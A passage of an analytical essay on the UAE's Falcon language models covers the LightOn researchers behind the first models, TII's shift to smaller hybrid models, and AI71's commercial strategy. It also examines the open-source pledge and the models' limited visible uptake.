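In a 2024 Project Syndicate article that opens with the example of Falcon, Angela Zhang argues instead that authoritarian governments have an advantage in AI because they can direct state money and companies towards it and give developers personal data that Western firms would struggle to obtain. She concludes that a democracy could not replicate the UAE's approach.

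The part about money fits Falcon, since a state institute spent millions of dollars on models that it then gave away. But the French government funded BLOOM, so democracies can do this too, if perhaps less quickly. The part about data does not fit. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes how the main training dataset was made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that any laboratory can use. Al Bannai did tell TIME that "the real jewel is in the private data", such as hospital records, but he was talking about future proprietary models. Zhang also writes that the UAE has unrestricted access to chips, which is hard to reconcile with G42's troubles in Washington.

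### Recruitment

TIME's profile concludes that the release "worked", both for credibility and for attracting talent, but gives no hiring figures. The broadest figure available, cited by Al Khatib, is that 120,000 people worked in AI or related fields in the UAE in September 2023, up from 30,000 two years earlier. People in related fields must make up much of that total, as Worldcrunch counts only 20,000 computer scientists who specialise in AI. Falcon-40B had been available for only the last four months of those two years, so it can't explain most of the growth.

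Hacid often recruits directly from French schools, according to Worldcrunch. A young engineer from Paris who had just joined TII said the salaries "have nothing to do with France, so it was a no-brainer". This is only one engineer's explanation, but it was about pay, not openness. Hacid moved to the Gulf in 2014, long before Falcon could have attracted him.

The UAE has had an AI university since 2019 but still relies heavily on foreigners. Faheem Ahamed, a director at G42, called finding staff "a huge challenge", and a European investor in Dubai thought the country would need to train a whole generation. TII is also looking for researchers abroad, and plans to open a laboratory inside Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, so that its staff can work with Mila's scientists every day.

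### Who built the first models

Worldcrunch describes Falcon as designed entirely in the UAE under Hacid's leadership. The research papers on the first generation support neither claim.

TII was working with LightOn, a French AI company, before Falcon existed. TII says the two signed a memorandum under which it would draw on LightOn's "know-how in large language models". In April 2022 they presented Noor, an Arabic model with 10 billion parameters (*Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR*, 2022).

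The June 2023 paper on the Falcon dataset, by Penedo and colleagues, lists five of its nine authors at LightOn (Guilherme Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Julien Launay) and the other four at TII. The main Falcon paper, by Almazrouei and colleagues that November, lists all fourteen of its authors, including those five, under TII. The five may have changed employers in between, or TII may have simplified the list.

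Either way, people from LightOn did much of the most specialised work. The three researchers who ran the main training and later founded Adaptive were among the five. Almazrouei and colleagues also credit two of them, Pannier and Hesslow, with the software that spread training over thousands of chips. Launay shared the leadership with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah of TII. Hacid is not among the authors.

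TII found the core of its first team through a partnership, before it had released anything that might attract them. Publishing a model with named authors promotes them as well as the laboratory, and Falcon probably made it easier for Adaptive's founders to start their company. LightOn also benefited, as it built its own language model for businesses, Alfred-40B-1023, on Falcon-40B, according to ActuIA.

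Openness may still have attracted some researchers. TII offers high pay, plenty of computing power and the chance to release their work, so a list of the people it hired can't show which of these persuaded them. Demand for language-model researchers also rose everywhere after ChatGPT's release.

A better test would compare TII with a laboratory that offered similar pay and computing power but kept its models closed. If openness attracts researchers, TII should hire equally good people for less money, or keep them longer. Asking recruits which other offers they had turned down would also help.

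TII's job application records may allow a rougher test of whether the release helped recruitment. TII announced Falcon-40B on 15 March 2023 but did not make it available to download until 25 May. If applications rose in March and barely changed after May, news of a strong model was probably enough to attract applicants. If they rose only after May, the release is a likelier cause, although Falcon also topped the leaderboard four days after it. Applications to TII's cryptography and propulsion centres over the same months would help to show how much of any rise was unrelated to Falcon.

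## From the largest open model to small models and paid services

TII has not released another model as large as Falcon-180B. Its next model, released eight months later, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest since then has had 34 billion. Meanwhile, ATRC began selling Falcon-based products through AI71. Both changes are relevant to why the council gives models away. Small models are easier to use but usually attract less attention, and a company that sells products has a reason to keep some of its work private.

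### The models after 180B

| Model | Released | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | A version that reads images |
| Falcon Mamba | By September 2024 | 7 billion | A design without attention |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion | A range of small sizes |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | 7 billion | Native Arabic training text |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | A hybrid design for long texts |
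| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3 to 34 billion | The hybrid design in Arabic |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | The Emirati dialect |

The Emirati embassy in Washington announced Falcon 2 under the headline *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* (2024). *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model surpassed Falcon-40B with little more than a quarter of the parameters. Falcon-40B had scored 21.5 percent on a set of grade-school maths problems, and *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) gives Falcon 2's score as 53.8. But Falcon 2 was slightly behind on ARC and HellaSwag, two of the four tests that had put Falcon-40B at the top of the leaderboard. Falcon 2 took much less computing to train than Falcon-180B, with about 670,000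 chip-hours for the first three of its four training stages, compared with roughly 7 million for Falcon-180B.

In September 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o. There is no sign that TII has released it. In EnterpriseAM's later feature *Homegrown AI models pivot to smaller models, native Arabic data*, the TII researcher Basma El Amel Boussaha still described audio and video as planned additions. In October 2026 TII launched two much more modest models. Falcon-ASR, with 1.6 billion parameters, turns speech into text, and a lightweight companion model extracts Arabic text from images and documents.

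The main model in that launch, Falcon-Emirati, is for people who speak the local dialect. Hacid said that the existing model could recognise Emirati words but did not necessarily grasp what the speaker meant. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of everyday speech, heritage and poetry, and beat every open Arabic or multilingual model in the comparison, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The claim does not cover closed models such as ChatGPT. TII had presented Alyah on Hugging Face in January.

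### Why Falcon-H1 combines two designs

The first Falcon models were transformers, the standard design for language models. To produce each new token, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which draws on stored data about every earlier token. As the text gets longer, the stored data grows and each new token takes longer to produce. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention. It keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it needs no more memory to produce the 100,000th token than the hundredth.

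A model that keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read has to lose some detail. Earlier studies had found that such models lagged behind transformers at copying text and at learning from examples in a prompt. Zuo and colleagues thought that good data and training could make up for much of this, and their model matched several transformers of similar size. But TII brought attention back in Falcon-H1. Each layer runs attention and a state-space component side by side on the same input, then combines the results. Attention can look up an exact name or figure from many pages back, while the state-space component does most of the processing. In TII's small trials, models did best when attention got only an eighth of the available channels.

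The technical report *Falcon-H1* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much memory this saves. For each token, every layer stores a "key" and a "value" in each of its storage heads. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes.

- Falcon 2 has 60 layers with eight such heads, so it stores 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 246 kilobytes per token.
- The 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 has 44 layers with two such heads, so it stores about 45 kilobytes per token.

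Falcon-H1 can process a text of about 262,000 tokens, for which it would store about 12 GB. Falcon 2 would need about 64 GB for the same text, if it could process that much (TII trained it on at most 8,192 tokens at a time). Falcon-H1's state-space component adds roughly a tenth of a gigabyte, however long the text is. Falcon-H1 needs less storage partly because of its hybrid design, but also because it has fewer layers than Falcon 2.

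TII found that the 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon read long inputs up to four times as fast as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and wrote up to eight times as fast. Qwen, a transformer, was slightly faster on short texts, which TII attributed to better-developed software for attention. Falcon's design would therefore greatly speed up a hospital's summaries of long patient files, but not a chatbot's answers to short questions.

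TII's report cites several earlier hybrid models, and PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) lists others from Alibaba, Nvidia and IBM.

### What it takes to run a Falcon model

A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so 180 billion parameters need about 360 GB and 7 billion need about 14 GB. Compressing each parameter to half a byte (four bits) cuts this to a quarter but loses some accuracy.

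| Model | Two bytes per parameter | Four bits per parameter | Hardware at two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 360 GB | 90 GB | About eight 80 GB data-centre chips |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 68 GB | 17 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Falcon 2 11B | 22 GB | 5.5 GB | One 24 GB card |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | One 24 GB card |
| Falcon-H1 0.5B | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | A laptop |

Falcon-180B's parameters would fit on five 80 GB chips, but the model also needs working memory, and TII recommends about eight chips in its model card. Around the time of its release, Pinecone, a database company, estimated that keeping it online could easily cost $20,000 a month. TII designed the much smaller Falcon 2 to run on one 24 GB chip. Its parameters take up 22 GB, and a text of the maximum length takes up the other 2 GB, at 246 kilobytes per token.

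NVIDIA has since compressed Falcon-180B to four bits per parameter so that it fits on a single H200 chip, and reported accuracy of at least 95 percent of the uncompressed model's. But the H200 is an expensive data-centre chip, while the same compression would let a 7-billion-parameter model run on an ordinary laptop.

The move to smaller models probably matters more for access than any change TII made to its licences. A free licence for Falcon-180B was of little use to a university department or clinic without eight data-centre chips. A clinic can run a 7-billion-parameter model on one card and keep patient records on its own machines.

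Small models can still need a great deal of computing time to get their best results. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report that their 7-billion-parameter model, which fits in 14 GB of memory, scored 83.1 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and competed with models of up to 32 billion parameters. It reached its best score on that test, 96.7 percent, when the researchers had it attempt each problem many times in parallel, abandoned attempts in which its confidence was low and combined the remaining answers. Their main comparison allows up to 512 attempts per problem. Users who don't need the higher score can skip the repeated attempts.

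### A choice or a retreat

TII's leaders present the small models as a matter of principle. When ATRC launched Falcon-H1, Al Bannai said that AI leadership was "not about scale for the sake of scale", Reuters reported. Aaraj told Computer Weekly that the approach was "architectural innovation, not just bigger models". Hacid called efficiency a deliberate priority for Falcon-H1R, according to TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*.

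Boussaha gave EnterpriseAM a plainer account. She said the trend had moved towards smaller models and "this is something that we also followed". She added that small models are easier for startups and universities to adapt. Her account fits the dates better. Malartic and colleagues introduced Falcon 2 as part of a trend that already included small models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Four months later Al Bannai was still promising a larger model, though he also wanted better performance from less. TII seems to have changed course before it firmly adopted the principle.

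Cost only partly explains the move to smaller models. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. For Falcon-180B this rule gives about 43,750 petaflop-days, close to the 43,500 that TII reported. For the largest Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens, it gives about 42,000. So TII used nearly as much computation on its smaller 2025 flagship as on Falcon-180B in 2023. Newer chips will have made that computation cheaper, but most of the saving from a smaller model goes to the people who run it.

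Hacid said in November 2026 that Falcon had proved advanced AI does not necessarily require enormous computing resources (Al Bayan, *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). That is true of using Falcon and of training its smallest versions, but much less true of training the largest Falcon-H1.

Competition had grown by 2025, when American companies were spending billions, and the amount of computation that had put Falcon first among open models in 2023 now achieved much less. Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, a Bloomberg story from May 2025, reported that Falcon had dropped out of the top 500 on Hugging Face's leaderboard by April and had far fewer users than Meta's models and other rivals. Other companies in the region took different approaches. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 gave priority to data centres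 and to investments in companies such as OpenAI, and that some Emirati firms began adapting existing models for particular business uses. European developers were struggling too. The Circuit's *Mideast companies reconsider the high cost of AI leadership* names Germany's Aleph Alpha and Britain's Stability AI among the ventures that had scaled back or collapsed.

The fall out of the top 500 was less serious than it sounds, because people could submit their own retrained versions of popular models, so a single strong model from Meta or Alibaba could fill many places. The ranking also predates Falcon-H1. But TII had heavily promoted the same leaderboard when Falcon was first, and the user numbers are harder to discount, because even a small model does little for access if few people use it.

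It is hard to say whether the newer models have reversed this. The usual figure for Falcon's popularity, 43 million downloads, dates from early 2024, before they came out. TII's claim that the largest Falcon-H1 rivals models of 70 billion parameters rests mostly on its own evaluations. Falcon-H1 Arabic has better outside support because it leads the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. It already led at its launch, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). Arabic may be an area where TII can lead at its current level of spending.

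### What AI71 sells

ATRC launched AI71 on 28 November 2023, less than three months after it released Falcon-180B. VentureOne would take the company to market. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* described a hybrid business in which the base models would stay open and AI71 would earn money from what it built on them. AI71 planned specialised products for law, medicine and education (LAW71, RAZI71 and ASK71), models trained on private data, and systems that customers could run on their own premises.

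The arrangement makes sense for a newcomer because TII pays for the research, customers can download the model and try it for free before paying, and a ministry unwilling to send its files to an American cloud service might pay for help running a model in its own building. At the launch, Al Bannai said customers would have to give an AI system their most sensitive data to get useful analysis, and he promised to return control to "the owner of the data", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*.

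AI71 is vulnerable because it has no exclusive claim on Falcon. Any consultancy can download the same model, adapt it and sell the result, or do the same with a better model from China. AI71 therefore needs something that competitors can't download. Al Bannai's candidate was the data held by the country's large organisations, which he told The National was "the fuel in the AI era".

### The pledge and the private data

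At the launch, Al Bannai also made "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models", according to AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise*. Ten months later he told TIME that the "real jewel" was private data, such as the records of hospitals and state-backed industries.

These remarks don't contradict each other. The pledge covers Falcon, while the private data would go into separate proprietary models for government and business clients. Nobody should want hospital records in a model that anyone can download, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Nor did Al Bannai hide the commercial side, since he coupled the pledge with a promise of "deliberate commercialisation". (The "owner" who regains control of the data seems to be the hospital, though, and it is unclear what say its patients would have.)

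But the pledge is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't specify how good the open models must be or how soon TII must release them, so TII could honour it with modest general-purpose models while keeping the most useful ones private. Middle East AI News understood it even more narrowly, as a commitment to keep the three 2023 models available. If Al Bannai is right about where the value lies, the public gets the less valuable part.

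Falcon Arabic is a more direct test because it carries the Falcon name. According to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*, it was not available for download when TII announced it in May 2025, although the Falcon-H1 models were. People could try it only on a website, which *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors* calls an "online playground". Taken literally, this fell short of the pledge, at least at first. Al Bayan likewise mentions access to Falcon-Emirati only through TII's own Falcon Chat platform. TII may want to test its Arabic models before releasing them. It may also see them as its most marketable products.

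Hacid, at least, still makes the original argument. He said in Al Bayan in November 2026 that sharing models, benchmarks and research builds trust, attracts talent and lets other institutions build on the results.

### Few visible customers

AI71 announced seven partnerships at its launch. Five were with organisations that would mainly supply, develop or promote its products, including Amazon for computing power and the data company CNTXT for labelling. The other two were with government offices. According to Trends MENA's *TAMM partners with AI71 to use UAE's Falcon series LLMs*, one of these offices, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, later agreed to use Falcon in TAMM, the emirate's public services platform, to answer users' queries and help improve services. This is a real use for the model, but the buyer and the seller belong to the same government, so the agreement is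 weak evidence of whether anyone else would pay.

The May 2025 agreement with Amazon was meant to widen the market. It would let developers use the latest Falcon models through Amazon's Bedrock Marketplace and pay only for what they used. AI71's products were already on sale in Amazon's software marketplace. Amazon (2025) wrote of "access for millions of customers globally", but those are Amazon's customers, and the announcement includes no sales figures for Falcon or AI71.

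AI71 has money to invest. In June 2026 it co-led a $60 million funding round for CNTXT AI, according to Entrepreneur UK's *CNTXT AI Raises US$60 Million in Series A Funding Round* (2026). But a company with a state parent can invest without earning much from customers, and there seems to be no public figure for AI71's revenue.

Inside the UAE, the difficulty may be putting AI systems to use. TIME reported in 2024 that a version of Falcon was being introduced in the health system, but little public information is available about the results. Mohammad Abu Sheikh, CNTXT AI's chief executive, told EnterpriseAM that clients were interested but rollout was tricky. A free model does not provide the infrastructure and good data that he said local firms need first.

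Some buyers may not need a local model. Jay Goldman, chief executive of Sensei Labs, a business software firm with public-sector clients in the UAE, told EnterpriseAM that the firm saw growing demand for products in Arabic but got better results from general-purpose models with much larger training sets. It used standard Arabic and let clients adjust the terminology. One firm's experience with one kind of product may not hold for medicine or law, where wording matters more.

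Abu Dhabi's government is also buying AI from other suppliers. On 2 November 2026 it signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The signing followed a meeting between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince who had formally launched AI71. Government and education were two of the four sectors AI71 had set out to serve. Abu Dhabi evidently thinks it still needs a closed American model alongside its own open one, though a large government can use several suppliers, and Falcon may well still be used for work that involves sensitive files.
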